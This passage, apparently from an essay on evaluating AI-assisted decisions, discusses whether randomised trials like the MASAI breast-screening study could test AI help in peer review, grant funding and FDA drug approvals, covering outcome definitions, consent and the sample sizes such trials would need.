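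The third condition, an agreed definition of the outcome, is hardest to meet in peer review and grant selection. A laboratory can confirm a cancer from a tissue sample, and the date of diagnosis determines whether it is an interval cancer. Scientists have no such test for a good paper or project. A conference could choose a narrower outcome, such as the number of serious errors found in accepted papers by specialists who don't know which process accepted them. This would also shorten the wait, though it would not measure originality. Drug trials have well-defined outcomes such as survival, but whether an approval was right depends on how people weigh the drug's benefits against its harms.

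Consent may be the easiest condition to meet. Women learned about MASAI from their screening invitations and could opt out, and an ethics authority waived written consent. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out. Conferences already run randomised experiments on reviewing, and a funder could announce one in its call for proposals. If people still read every proposal, applicants would probably object less than they did to CRANE's rejections. The FDA could randomise which applications its staff review with AI help, without randomising the approvals themselves, which would be indefensible. All applications would face the same legal standard, although companies might object if one group had to wait longer.

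Even then, a trial needs enough cases. Suppose a funder supports the top 15% of applications, and AI help raises the correlation between a panel's scores and later results from 0.10 to 0.15. The funder would need about 2,600 funded projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. La Caixa funded 34 in 2025, so at that rate it would need about 150 years. NeurIPS accepts more than 5,000 papers a year and could run a trial of that size in one round.

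Drug regulators make far fewer decisions than breast screening programmes. If 5% of approved drugs later proved useless or harmful, and AI help halved that share, the FDA would need about 900 approvals in each group for the same chance of detecting the difference. At 36 new drugs a year, reaching the total of 1,800 would take 50 years.
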